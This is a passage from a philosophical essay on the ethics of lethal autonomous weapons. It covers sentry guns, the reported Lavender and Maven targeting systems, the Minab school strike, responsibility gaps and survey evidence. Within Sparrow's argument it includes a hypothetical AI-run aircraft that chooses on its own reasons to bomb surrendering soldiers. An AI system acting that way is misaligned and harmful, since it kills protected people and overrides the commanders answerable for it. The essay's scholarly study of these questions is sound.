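Peter Asaro, a philosopher who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, reaches the same conclusion by looking at the people who give orders. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, quotes him as a clear representative of the view that human dignity rules these weapons out. Asaro accepts that armies delegate authority from the commander-in-chief down to the private. But at every level, a human being accepts both the authority and responsibility for using it, and whoever delegated it must still supervise. A machine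 cannot accept that responsibility, so in his view it cannot receive the authority. He adds that the law needs a human being to act as its agent, whether or not morality does.

Asaro compares killing in war with legal justice. Skerker and colleagues quote him describing due process as a right to "question the rules and the appropriateness of their application". A defendant can argue that a law was never meant for a case like his, and a judge can agree, but a program that applies the law as written cannot consider the argument.

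The comparison suits an arrest or an execution better than a firefight. The soldier walking towards the guard post would get no hearing from a human sentry either. He can plead only by surrendering, which the SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise. Asaro could answer that a human sentry, like the corporal in section 4, might respond to something that no rule covers, but that is partly a claim about performance. Without that claim, Asaro's argument depends on the premise that only a responsible agent can hold authority over life, which MacIntosh and others dispute. The martial contract at least offers a reason for this premise, by explaining what the victim agreed to.

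### Respect between persons

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow looks for what makes the killing wrong in the relationship between the killer and the person killed. He builds on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1972 that anything we do to people on purpose, even in war, must be "aimed at" them as subjects. You are responding to a man when you shoot him because he is attacking you, but not when you bomb his family to make him give up. Sparrow suggests that when a machine picks the target, nobody seems to stand in any relationship to the person who dies.

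Skerker and colleagues doubt that Nagel's principle supports this. They think it concerns why someone becomes a target, and that a machine could meet it by attacking people only for something they chose to do, such as taking up arms. On their reading, Nagel would object to attacking someone merely for being in a certain area. The SGR-A1 may fail that test, since Velez-Green reports that Samsung's engineers programmed it to treat any human in the DMZ as an enemy. He thinks this is reasonable because no civilians live there and most refugees from North Korea leave through China. But a few people might still cross the zone to escape, and they would depend on the gun's ability to recognise surrender. A human sentry with orders to shoot on sight would treat them just as badly, so the problem is not unique to machines.

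Sparrow himself raises the doubt that the robot may be only the means by which an officer kills, in which case the relationship is between the officer and the target. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away almost never knows who is there, and someone who lays a mine cannot know who will step on it. If these people can still respect those they kill, it is hard to see why an officer with a sentry gun could not.

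Sparrow therefore falls back on convention, arguing that what counts as respectful treatment depends partly on what people generally take it to mean. Mutilating a corpse causes no pain, yet it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Sparrow takes public hostility to killer robots as a sign that sending a machine to kill people expresses similar contempt, by treating them as vermin. Kahn gives the example of a derelict university building full of disease-carrying pests. Few people would mind if the university sent in a robot to kill the pests, but many would mind if the robot hunted human beings.

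This explains how the soldier's death could wrong him even though a human sentry would have fired an identical bullet. But a wrong that depends on convention can disappear when the convention changes. If armies guarded their borders with such guns for fifty years, a death by sentry gun might come to mean only that the border was closed. Sparrow admits that this makes the case weaker than many critics would like, though he thinks it is strong enough to justify a ban. He notes that people once regarded chemical weapons as legitimate and changed their views only after a long argument. The example shows that people can turn against a weapon they once accepted, but they could also come to accept one they now oppose.

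### Whether the gun is a tool

The most direct reply to the martial contract is that the gun is not an agent. Soldiers let their enemies shoot them with rifles without giving any permission to the rifles. An anonymous reviewer put this to Skerker and colleagues as a dilemma. If a weapon is too simple to follow the moral rules of war, it is a tool, and the officer kills with it. If it is advanced enough to follow them, it must understand something about the value of life, and soldiers could give it permission.

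The paper concedes the point about simple weapons. This concession matters more than the paper suggests, because it seems to cover the SGR-A1. SIPRI says that sentry guns recognise people mainly by heat and movement and cannot tell soldiers from civilians. By the paper's own standard, then, the reply fully defeats the argument in this case, because an officer who used a sentry gun would be killing with a tool, and the soldier at the guard post would have no complaint under the martial contract.

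For more advanced weapons, the authors answer that following the rules well does not require moral understanding. They distinguish between factual mistakes, such as taking a camera for a gun, moral mistakes, such as giving too little weight to a bystander's life, and practical mistakes, such as reacting too late. A machine could break the rules less often than soldiers do just by seeing better and reacting faster. It might therefore be good enough to take over choosing targets even if it cannot have duties.

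This shows that a machine can perform well without being a moral agent, but not quite that such a machine stops being a tool. The result is also odd, because improving the gun would make things worse for the soldier. A killing by a crude gun that fires at anything warm would respect the contract, but a killing by one that carefully checked for weapons and signs of surrender would violate it.

The same difficulty affects the comparison with older weapons. Skerker and colleagues can explain why artillery and long-range missiles are acceptable, since a person who can understand what killing means still aims them. A mine is harder to explain, because nobody aims it at the person who steps on it. They can either call it a simple tool and accept the odd result, or condemn it too. The comparison does not refute their argument, but it makes the argument harder to accept than it first seemed.

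Step 6 has a further problem that does not depend on what the gun is. A homeowner can let a neighbour's dog run through her garden by giving the neighbour permission, which covers what the dog does even though a dog cannot hold a permission itself. Soldiers could similarly permit enemy officers to use sentry guns without giving the guns any permission. In reply to a related suggestion, Skerker and colleagues say that the officer does not count as targeting the people the machine picks. But that matters only if soldiers have agreed to nothing beyond being targeted by a person, and they could agree to more.

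Soldiers might even have good reason to permit such a death. The paper works out the terms of the contract partly by asking which rules would benefit both armies, and both could gain by allowing the guns if the guns spared more people who were trying to surrender. This reply defeats the claim that soldiers could never permit such a death, but not the weaker claim that they haven't. Whether they have depends on how soldiers understand their profession. One author, who has long worked with the American military, reports that its members overwhelmingly accept that soldiers on both sides have equal rights to fight, but that does not tell us what they think about machines. One author also admits to finding death by robot no more horrifying than death by terrorist, which may be another sign of disagreement.

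### Soldiers who never agreed

The soldier in the example was a volunteer, but both Koreas rely on conscripts, whom Skerker and colleagues postpone discussing. If conscripts have given up no rights, then a human sentry wrongs a conscript by shooting him as much as a sentry gun would. If conscripts are liable to be killed for some other reason, that reason may also make them liable to be killed by machines.

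One possible reply is that the contract rests on the duty to let other countries' just institutions work, which conscripts also have, and not on anyone's express agreement. Institutions already act through machines. A tourist has to stop at a foreign red light as well as for a foreign police officer, although the light understands nothing. Being shot is incomparably worse than waiting at a junction, so this doesn't prove that a state may use sentry guns. It does suggest that the duty to support an institution need not end when the institution starts using machines.

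The contract also covers only soldiers who fight for what the paper calls basically just states, which largely respect their people's rights and enforce the law fairly. North Korea is not one. Its soldiers would therefore have no permission under the contract to attack South Koreans, and it is unclear how they could take part in an exchange of permissions. A South Korean sentry may presumably still shoot a North Korean soldier who attacks, but something other than the contract would have to explain why.

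The obvious explanation is that the attacker loses his right to life by attacking. Many philosophers think liability in war generally works this way, so that those who fight for an unjust cause lose rights that their opponents keep. If the attacker has lost the right entirely, and not just against particular people, it may not matter whether a human or a machine stops him. Similarly, a burglar can hardly complain that he was stopped by a guard dog and not by the owner. The objector can reply that some rights are lost only against certain parties. A convicted thief has lost some of his right to go free, but only the state may imprison him, and a neighbour who locked him up would wrong him. In the same way, an attacker may lose his right to life only against other people. Whether he does is probably the deepest disagreement about the sentry gun, and it is hard to settle.

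### When death by machine is the lesser evil

Some replies accept that the gun may wrong the soldier but argue that an officer should sometimes use it anyway. Kahn reports that critics have dismissed dignity as a useless or "squishy" idea. He keeps the idea, treating dignity as a high moral status that people have because they can govern their own lives, but he doubts that every use of an autonomous weapon must violate it.

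In one of Kahn's examples, an officer fighting a just war has to capture a place called Point Delta. The only soldiers available would probably fail to spare civilians, but some very advanced machines would accurately distinguish civilians from fighters. Kahn thinks concern for dignity permits the officer to use the machines, and requires it if capturing Point Delta would also prevent large-scale attacks on the dignity of civilians. He then supposes that well-disciplined soldiers are available, but that the machines would be even more accurate. He thinks the officer should still send the machines, unless something else counts against it.

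To defend this, Kahn grants for the sake of argument that sending a machine shows contempt for enemy soldiers. But he distinguishes basic dignity from less basic kinds. Torture and enslavement violate basic dignity because they damage people's ability to direct their own lives. He argues that failing to protect civilians as well as possible threatens their basic dignity, while expressing contempt does not by itself do this kind of damage to anyone. Because basic dignity comes first, he concludes that the officer should use the machines.

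This is a good answer to Sparrow, whose objection is mainly about what the killing expresses. It is weaker against the martial contract, where the complaint is that the officer had no right to have a machine kill the soldier. Wrongful killing damages a person's ability to direct his life as badly as anything can. Kahn's ranking also makes no difference at an empty border, where there are no civilians to protect.

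MacIntosh uses an example in which a sentry gun protects civilians. Fighters from the Islamic State are about to overrun your village, and an automatic sentry is your only defence. He says you would surely switch it on and would be right to, and few people would disagree. But the example shows only that saving the village matters more than how the attackers die. MacIntosh partly intends it that way, since he also calls dignity a luxury that must sometimes give way. Skerker and colleagues could agree with him about the village, because they do not claim that their objection always outweighs the lives at stake. In any case, the attackers would not be parties to the martial contract.

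He also imagines that you have lost a battle, face capture, and can choose between a slow beheading and a quick death from a suicide machine. MacIntosh expects you to choose the machine, and not only because it is quick. A human killer could take pity on you and does not, and you may see contempt in his face. A machine is more like an earthquake, with nobody to plead with. The example defeats the claim that death by machine is always more degrading than death at human hands. MacIntosh allows that death by machine can sometimes be worse, since a dying person might prefer to be killed by a loving spouse rather than by a euthanasia machine.

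The example is less effective against an objection about authority. The prisoner orders his own death, so the machine acts with permission from the only person entitled to give it on the respect-based reading. An enemy soldier at a guard post has given no such permission. MacIntosh also mentions a machine that decides for itself that all hope is lost and kills you painlessly before the enemy arrives. Many people who would accept the first machine would hesitate over the second, even if it always judged correctly.

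Human sentries get tired, bored and frightened, and Seoul is only 35 miles from the border. Velez-Green argues that a gun that fired without waiting for permission could respond faster to waves of attackers, making a North Korean attack less likely to succeed and perhaps less likely to happen. If he is right, such guns might save many more soldiers than they killed. But that would not make the killing of any one soldier respectful, and the guns could also fire by mistake and start the war they were meant to prevent.

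### A gun that errs less than a sentry

In the opening example, a human sentry would also have fired, and an officer answers for the death, so the example already meets the equal-performance test. Now suppose the gun does better than human sentries. To use invented figures, say that of every 100 enemy soldiers who approach a post, 90 attack and 10 try to surrender. Human sentries and the gun both shoot all the attackers, but the humans also mistakenly shoot three of the surrendering soldiers, while the gun shoots one.

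On the practical reading, the gun is better because it saves two people who should have lived. MacIntosh would agree, since he thinks what matters is "meaningful moral control", by which he means that the right thing happens, whoever or whatever brings it about. On the martial contract, if the gun is advanced enough for the argument to apply, the officer who uses it wrongs 91 people, compared with the human sentries' three, because Skerker and colleagues hold that no target of such a machine is legitimate.

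So the objection passes the test, but much depends on how serious the wrong is, and the paper does not settle that. If each of the 90 attackers suffers something as bad as an ordinary unlawful killing, the officer has done something close to mass murder, and no realistic improvement in accuracy could justify it. That is hard to believe of an officer defending a border against people the sentries could have shot anyway. The wrong may be closer to what the impostor surgeon does to a patient who recovers, in which case it would be real, but two lives might be enough to outweigh it.

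Often nobody would have to choose between fewer mistakes and a human decision. Asaro argues that if machines become better at recognising who may be attacked, they should advise the person who fires. At the guard post, the gun could warn the sentry that a man was raising his hands, and the sentry would decide whether to fire. He might then make only one mistake instead of three, and a person would still have made the decision each time. The arrangement fails when an attack comes too fast for anyone to respond, the case that worries Velez-Green. It also fails if the sentry stops looking at the man and fires whenever the screen shows a target.

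## Target lists drawn up by software and approved by people

Israel and the United States have reportedly planned air strikes using software that proposes whom or what to strike. A person must approve each proposal before anyone attacks, though that decision may be a formality, like that of a sentry who fires whenever his screen shows a target. The software is not an autonomous weapon, because it doesn't attack anything itself, so someone who asks only that a human decide who dies would seem to have no objection to it.

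### Lavender in Gaza

+972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024) describes a program that the Israeli army allegedly used to find people to kill in Gaza. The magazine and its partner Local Call interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. By their account, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It was trained on data about known members. A book by the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit recommends such a system, without naming Lavender, and lists suspicious signs such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

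In earlier wars, the officers said, the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and intelligence staff had cross-checked the evidence against each one. After 7 October the army decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing in their homes, whatever their rank. At its peak, Lavender flagged 37,000 people, most of them junior.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people on the list and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the evidence behind them. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women and a woman on the list was probably a mistake.

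The army denied having a kill list or using AI to incriminate anyone, and described the systems as "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination". It also said that an analyst must independently examine every target. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the article names none of its sources, and said it could not verify their claims. The calculations below assume that the officers told the truth.

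### What a reviewer can check in 20 seconds

If "dozens" means 60, B. spent 20 minutes a day deciding that 60 people could die. The table shows how long reviewing the whole list would take at different speeds.

| Time per person | People one officer can review in eight hours | Eight-hour days for 50 officers to review 37,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1,440 | 0.5 |
| 5 minutes | 96 | 8 |
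| 30 minutes | 16 | 46 |

A more careful review would have been slow, but a large army might have managed it. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israel struck more than 22,000 targets in roughly the first ten weeks of the war, or about 320 a day. Twenty officers could have spent half an hour on each. Building a proper case against someone may take much longer, though many of the targets were buildings rather than people. One officer said that in war there is no time to build a case against every target. But he also said that a junior militant wasn't worth an officer's time, so the short check was at least partly a choice.

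More time would have helped only if the officers had used it to look at different evidence. Suppose Lavender flags 1,000 people, 100 of them by mistake, and 20 of those 100 are women (the 20 is an invented figure). An officer who checks only for women removes 20 names, which leaves 80 mistakes among 980 people and lowers the error rate from 10% to about 8%. The officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, militants' relatives, and people who had the same name and nickname as a militant. It could also flag a man whose father had given him an old phone. Any man wrongly flagged in these ways would pass B.'s check.

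At an error rate of 10%, a list of 37,000 contains 3,700 mistakes. The Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy, also says the army may have misidentified thousands of civilians. The real figure could well be higher. B. said that on days when the army ran short of targets, officers lowered the score needed to qualify, and the list then filled with police and civil defence workers. A sample from the earlier list is weak evidence about the people added by lowering the threshold. The magazine also says the sample tested for affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza as well as fighting there, so some people counted as correctly identified may not have been fighters.

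Yet civilians were probably in more danger from the army's rules on acceptable deaths than from misidentification. According to two of the officers, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and it usually bombed these men at home at night, with their families. In 100 such strikes, a 10% error rate would mean 10 wrong targets, while the rule would allow 1,500 to 2,000 civilian deaths. That was a limit and not an average, but commanders set it, and it would have applied even if every target had been correctly identified.

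### Maven and the school in Minab

The software company Palantir supplies the American system, Maven. American forces used it in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

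Most of what the public knows about the cause of the strike comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), the investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts in the office responsible for protecting civilians, and too much reliance on AI for work that used to take analysts hours. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

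*Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Shafirko, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Vesti, relays an earlier Bloomberg report that the United States had listed the site as military. According to that report, an intelligence analyst noticed some years before the war that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. Nobody had connected that tool to the official database from which the military chooses targets, so the commanders never learned that the building was now a school.

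If the database was wrong, Maven didn't create the error. But software that turns database entries into targets faster than people can check them makes old entries more dangerous.

David Petraeus, a retired American general, told a conference in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes. The Pentagon has not publicly settled the matter. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays an October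 Bloomberg story that the report had been nearly finished for months and that advisers to Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had told staff it would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

The American command responsible for the region tightened its procedures and began using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). That could help if the AI compares old entries with new images. A human reviewer with plenty of time but only the old images would probably have approved the school as a target too.

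### Whether approval keeps the choice in human hands

Someone who must approve each name on a list has selection authority on paper, because they can refuse, but they may never really use it. Every British law needs the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708, and nobody thinks the monarch chooses Britain's laws. B. similarly said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

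We can't judge an approver just by counting refusals, because someone who never refuses may have been given a perfect list. An army could learn more from a safe exercise in which an officer reviews a list of 500 known militants and 50 known civilians. If the officer removes 45 of the civilians and few of the militants, the officer is doing much of the selecting. The software is doing nearly all of it if the officer removes only two people, both women.

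Lavender held only part of the selection authority that B. gave up. People chose the data it learned from, which one source complained included civil defence workers. People also set the threshold. An officer who lowers it from 80 to 70 might add thousands of people to the list at once without knowing any of their names. That officer has more influence over who dies than B. does in a month of approvals, but no influence over which individuals the software picks.

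Jacobin's interview with Robert Sparrow, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), discusses a Russian drone that used AI to find gas tanks and killed three Ukrainian civilians. Sparrow doubted that the drone was fully autonomous, because a person had decided that it would attack gas tanks and had aimed it at a particular petrol station. People chose the target more precisely in this case than with Lavender, which nobody aimed at any particular person.

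Humans still held the positions of authority in both wars. Israeli commanders judged that junior militants were worth killing at home and decided how many neighbours and relatives could die with them. American leaders decided to go to war with Iran.

So having a person approve each target does answer the playing God objection as worded. The objection is that a machine takes a decision that isn't its to take, but here a person with authority takes every decision. If that person barely looks at the evidence, the fault is closer to what Aquinas called rashness, judging without enough certainty, rather than usurpation.

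More surprisingly, an approver like B. also seems to satisfy the martial contract, the argument by Skerker and colleagues that soldiers permit only other people to target them. It requires only that the killer could have thought about the value of the soldier's life, even if he didn't, and an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name could have done so. Awkwardly, this means that soldiers are wronged when a careful, advanced sentry gun targets them but not when a man rubber-stamps a list of their names. Skerker and colleagues could avoid this result by requiring the killer to actually think about the target, but then they would have to condemn much ordinary soldiering.

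The practical reading better explains what is wrong with a 20-second approval. On that reading, approval is valuable only to the extent that it prevents mistakes. Requiring approval could even do harm if it reassures the public and the officers without protecting anyone.

B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone there had lost people on 7 October. This is a serious point, because grief and anger make people kill when they shouldn't. But he also said that the machine's coldness "made it easier". By his account, his superiors were shouting for more targets, and under that pressure it might have been better if killing had been harder.

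### Sparrow's argument about responsibility

When an officer approves a name that software suggested and the name is wrong, it may be unclear whom to blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, built an influential case against autonomous weapons on this kind of problem. He imagines an aircraft run by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has identified them correctly and has its own reasons for bombing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a human had done this, we would put him on trial for a war crime.

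1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody whom we can fairly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We cannot fairly blame the programmers, because the machine learns from experience and makes choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. We cannot fairly blame the commander, because the commander's orders influence what the machine does but don't determine it.
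4. We cannot blame the machine, because blame makes sense only for something that we could punish, and a machine cannot suffer.

Conclusion: it is wrong to fight with such machines.

Sparrow defends the first premise partly by appealing to respect. He thinks the least we owe our enemies is that someone accepts responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for the killing and why it was done. He compares the machines to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to be held responsible for them.

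Sparrow also thinks that requiring human approval would solve the problem only for a time, because battles are getting faster and enemies can jam radio links, so an army that waits for approval will lose to one that doesn't. The problem can arise even while people still make the final decision. In his example, a fighter pilot's computer turns radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. If the pilot destroys an aircraft because the icon was wrong, it is not obvious that we can blame the pilot. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003, four years before he published the article, was in almost this position.

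But the argument doesn't fit Lavender very well. Premises 2 and 3 depend on the machine's choices being in some way its own, so that nobody else could foresee them. The Israeli army couldn't have predicted which names would be wrong, but by the officers' account it had measured how many would be. Someone who adopts a list knowing that one name in ten is a mistake can expect one strike in ten to hit the wrong man, so we can blame that person for accepting the risk.

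### Tolerable errors

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that Sparrow's gap exists, even for much more advanced machines. They use his comparison with child soldiers against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight, and nobody hesitates to hold Kony responsible for the people those children killed. If you give a dangerous job to someone who isn't quite fit for it, you are to blame for what happens, and Simpson and Müller think the same is true if you give it to a machine.

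Simpson and Müller do accept a narrower gap. If engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard and people die when a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, nobody is to blame, because a stronger bridge would have taken money that was needed more elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the reliability we should demand of a system its tolerance level. A weapon's tolerance level might allow it to attack one civilian for every 100 combatants. If everyone had done their job properly, nobody would be to blame for that civilian's death.

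They require the weapon to put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and to keep that risk as low as technology allows. They compare the civilians to villagers below a new dam. The dam might burst, but the villagers are safer than they were when the river flooded naturally.

Simpson and Müller use an example to answer the objection that it is unfair for one side's soldiers to escape all danger while the other side's civilians still face some. In the example, each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are likely. One policy would remove the risk for half of them and cut it to 1 in a million for the other half, leaving 10 likely deaths. The second group gains less than the first, but it would be strange for its members to object, since they are safer too.

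As the officers describe it, Lavender would probably fail both conditions. The second requires every feasible precaution, and a longer check was apparently feasible. The first is about the total risk to civilians, which depends on how many people an army attacks as well as how often it is wrong. Suppose officers working by hand approve 50 targets and get 2% wrong, which is one person, while software produces 37,000 targets and gets 1% wrong, which is 370 people. The software has half the error rate but endangers far more civilians. The equal-performance test in section 1 doesn't account for this, because it compares the same number of attacks on each side. A defender of Lavender could reply that the army would have bombed more indiscriminately without it, which might be true but would need evidence.

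### Killing on behalf of a community

Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, also denies that there is a responsibility gap, but for a different reason. Sparrow assumes that if an agent acts on its own ends, nobody else is responsible for what it does. Schieman replies that soldiers never act purely on their own ends. They kill on behalf of a political community, which directs them through their commanders, so soldiers and commanders have always shared responsibility for killing. The humans keep their share of responsibility even when a machine, which cannot bear any, is involved.

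Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl and killed her parents and sister. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, but he remained on duty. Schieman thinks Green's superiors were to blame for leaving him on duty, and would have been even if he had never killed the family, though this doesn't lessen Green's own blame. A commander who sends out a capable machine with no moral sense is in a similar position. After the Second World War, a court held the Japanese general Yamashita responsible for atrocities he should have known about, and Schieman would hold commanders to the same standard when they use machines. He answers Sparrow's complaint that this is unfair to commanders with "so much the worse for fairness".

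Schieman also discusses General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the firebombing of Japanese cities. Most people think LeMay was far more culpable than the crews who dropped the bombs, and it is hard to see how using robotic bombers would have made him less culpable. The same reasoning applies to whoever decided how many civilian deaths to allow for each junior militant targeted in Gaza.

The school in Minab is a harder case for Schieman. Somebody should have known that it was a school, because an American analyst had written down that the site had changed. But the analyst did nothing wrong, and the person who approved the strike may never have had access to the note. Other people failed to connect the two systems, let the images go out of date or cut the staff who protected civilians. If each of them has a small share of the blame, each can point to the others. Schieman may be right that the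 shares add up to full responsibility, but working out who has which share would require a thorough inquiry, and the Pentagon has not published its own. According to *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary of Bloomberg's report, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Someone could answer for the deaths, but so far nobody has.

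### Whether a responsibility gap is part of usurpation

Someone can usurp an authority and take full responsibility for doing so. Suppose a man breaks into a prison, shoots a murderer who is awaiting trial, then waits for the police and confesses. He is clearly to blame, but he has still made a decision that belonged to the court. Conversely, a court may convict an innocent person after a fair trial, on evidence that would have convinced anyone. In that case nobody has usurped any authority, and perhaps nobody is to blame.

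A responsibility gap is therefore a practical fault, not part of what usurpation means. Armies could largely fix it by testing their systems, keeping records and naming an officer who must answer for each strike. Those fixes should not satisfy someone who thinks a machine has no standing to choose who dies.

An objector might reply that people have the standing to make a decision partly because they can answer for it. This is roughly why Peter Asaro thinks a commander cannot give authority to a machine. If he is right, the gap in responsibility is a sign that the machine lacks standing. Finding an officer to take the blame would not help, because the officer would be answering for trusting the list, not for choosing the man who died.

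Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, also thinks an army cannot close the gap just by obeying the law. She traces the word "responsibility" to a Latin verb meaning "to pledge". On her account, being responsible means answering to the people one's action affects and treating them as human beings, not as data points.

Sparrow says a dead man's family is entitled to ask who was responsible for his death and why he was killed. An officer who approved the name in 20 seconds could answer the first question but not the second, because he never looked at the reasons. An officer who had spent an hour with the evidence, and could have rejected the name, could answer both even if software had suggested it, so the difference is mostly the time spent on review.

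## Experiments on why people object to machines that kill

Most of the reasons considered so far come from philosophers, lawyers and people who worked with the weapons. Many other people also dislike the idea of a machine that kills, and researchers have tried to find out why by asking them, or by changing the details of an imaginary attack to see whether the dislike goes away. In the equal-performance test, the machine is as accurate as a person and someone is accountable for what it does. If people still dislike the idea under those conditions, the practical reading can't fully explain why, but the metaphysical or the respect-based reading might.

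### Support for military AI in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports on a survey of 9,000 people. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 people each in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries (the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Spain, Italy and Finland). Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate).

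| What the AI does | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Supports planning | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for future air strikes |
| Makes suggestions during combat | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests ways to attack |
| Acts by itself | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

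In every country, people rated the lethal uses lower on average than the non-lethal ones, and the fully autonomous weapon lowest of all. Support for the lethal uses fell as the AI did more by itself, but the three non-lethal uses got similar ratings, so people seem fairly comfortable with automation when it isn't lethal.

Even the autonomous weapon had an average rating of at least 4, the middle of the scale, in every country surveyed except the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. People in China and Taiwan were more supportive of military AI in general and distinguished less between lethal and non-lethal uses, while Europeans distinguished more. But only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were somewhat more supportive. The survey did not cover Ukraine, Russia, Israel or South Korea, where people might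 have thought about these weapons more.

The best predictor of a person's support was how much good they expected AI to do for society, for example by helping the economy or helping governments manage crises. Each extra point on that seven-point measure went with 0.45 points more support for the six uses taken together. Each extra point of hawkishness (readiness to use military force) went with 0.17 points more. The researchers also asked whether people agreed with statements of principled opposition, such as that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People's answers made almost no difference to their support (−0.01).

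The researchers also looked at the autonomous weapon alone, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. Principled opposition had a stronger effect there (−0.17 on a common scale) than across all six uses (−0.02). Even for the weapon, expecting AI to be beneficial had an effect about four times as large (0.74).

This fits the practical reading fairly well. Someone who thinks a machine cannot hold authority over life has no obvious reason to drop that objection because AI helps the economy. But the survey doesn't meet the equal-performance test, because it included no information about how accurate any of the systems were. People who expect AI to do good may simply expect it to make fewer mistakes.

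The measure of principled opposition is also rather imprecise, because a person who thinks machines will always make terrible mistakes could agree with every statement in it. One of the statements calls lethal autonomous weapons morally unacceptable, so one would expect the measure to predict people's ratings of such a weapon much better than it did. Jungherr and colleagues note that their example was a defensive system, and they think the link would have been stronger with an offensive one.

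Another possibility is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question. That might also help explain why people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI, which the researchers had not expected. The researchers themselves suggest that people who find AI dangerous may not want their enemies to be the only ones who have it.

### Earlier surveys and the effect of context

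Earlier surveys that asked directly about autonomous weapons found more hostility. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka report in *Algorithmic Aversion?* that about 55% of Americans opposed the weapons in a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter. Soldiers were more opposed than the general public, even though the weapons might keep them out of danger. In *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013), Carpenter found the highest opposition among troops on active duty. They may have felt that an enemy deserves to face a person, as the martial contract would suggest, but they may also have seen more military equipment fail.

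In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) suspected that such answers depended on the lack of context. He repeated a version of Carpenter's question and added scenarios that gave people reasons to want the weapons. Opposition weakened considerably when the weapons were more militarily useful than the alternatives.

Carpenter replied in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that this design encouraged people to weigh costs and benefits and left out their moral concerns. Her criticism is reasonable, since people who read only about military advantages will probably think about those. But a question with no context has the opposite problem, because people may imagine a robot from a film.

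More recent polling shows a similar effect. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. Opinions changed when people imagined another country building them.

The two results suggest that few people treat their objection as absolute. They provide little evidence about the equal-performance test, because usefulness and rivalry are different from accuracy. A person can also think that a machine has no right to kill and still want their country to have such machines if its enemies do.

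### When the machine's decision turns out well

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), the psychologists Bigman and Gray tried to rule out the simplest practical explanation for this aversion, that people expect a machine to choose badly. They ran nine studies with people in the United States and Canada, and in several they told participants how the decision had turned out.

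In one study, 485 people read about a military drone that spots a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb of Baghdad. Half read that a computer called CompNet decides to fire a missile, and half read that a Colonel Jones decides. The strike either kills four children and misses the terrorist, or kills the terrorist and causes only minor injuries to a few civilians. Participants rated how acceptable it was for the computer or the colonel to make the decision. Across both outcomes, the computer scored 1.90 out of 5 and the colonel 3.53. A good outcome raised the ratings overall but did not significantly narrow the gap.

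That outcome was imperfect because civilians were injured, so another study used a scenario in which a risky operation succeeds completely on a child who would otherwise probably be paralysed. People still rated the computer that had chosen to operate lower than the doctor, at 2.71 versus 3.43.

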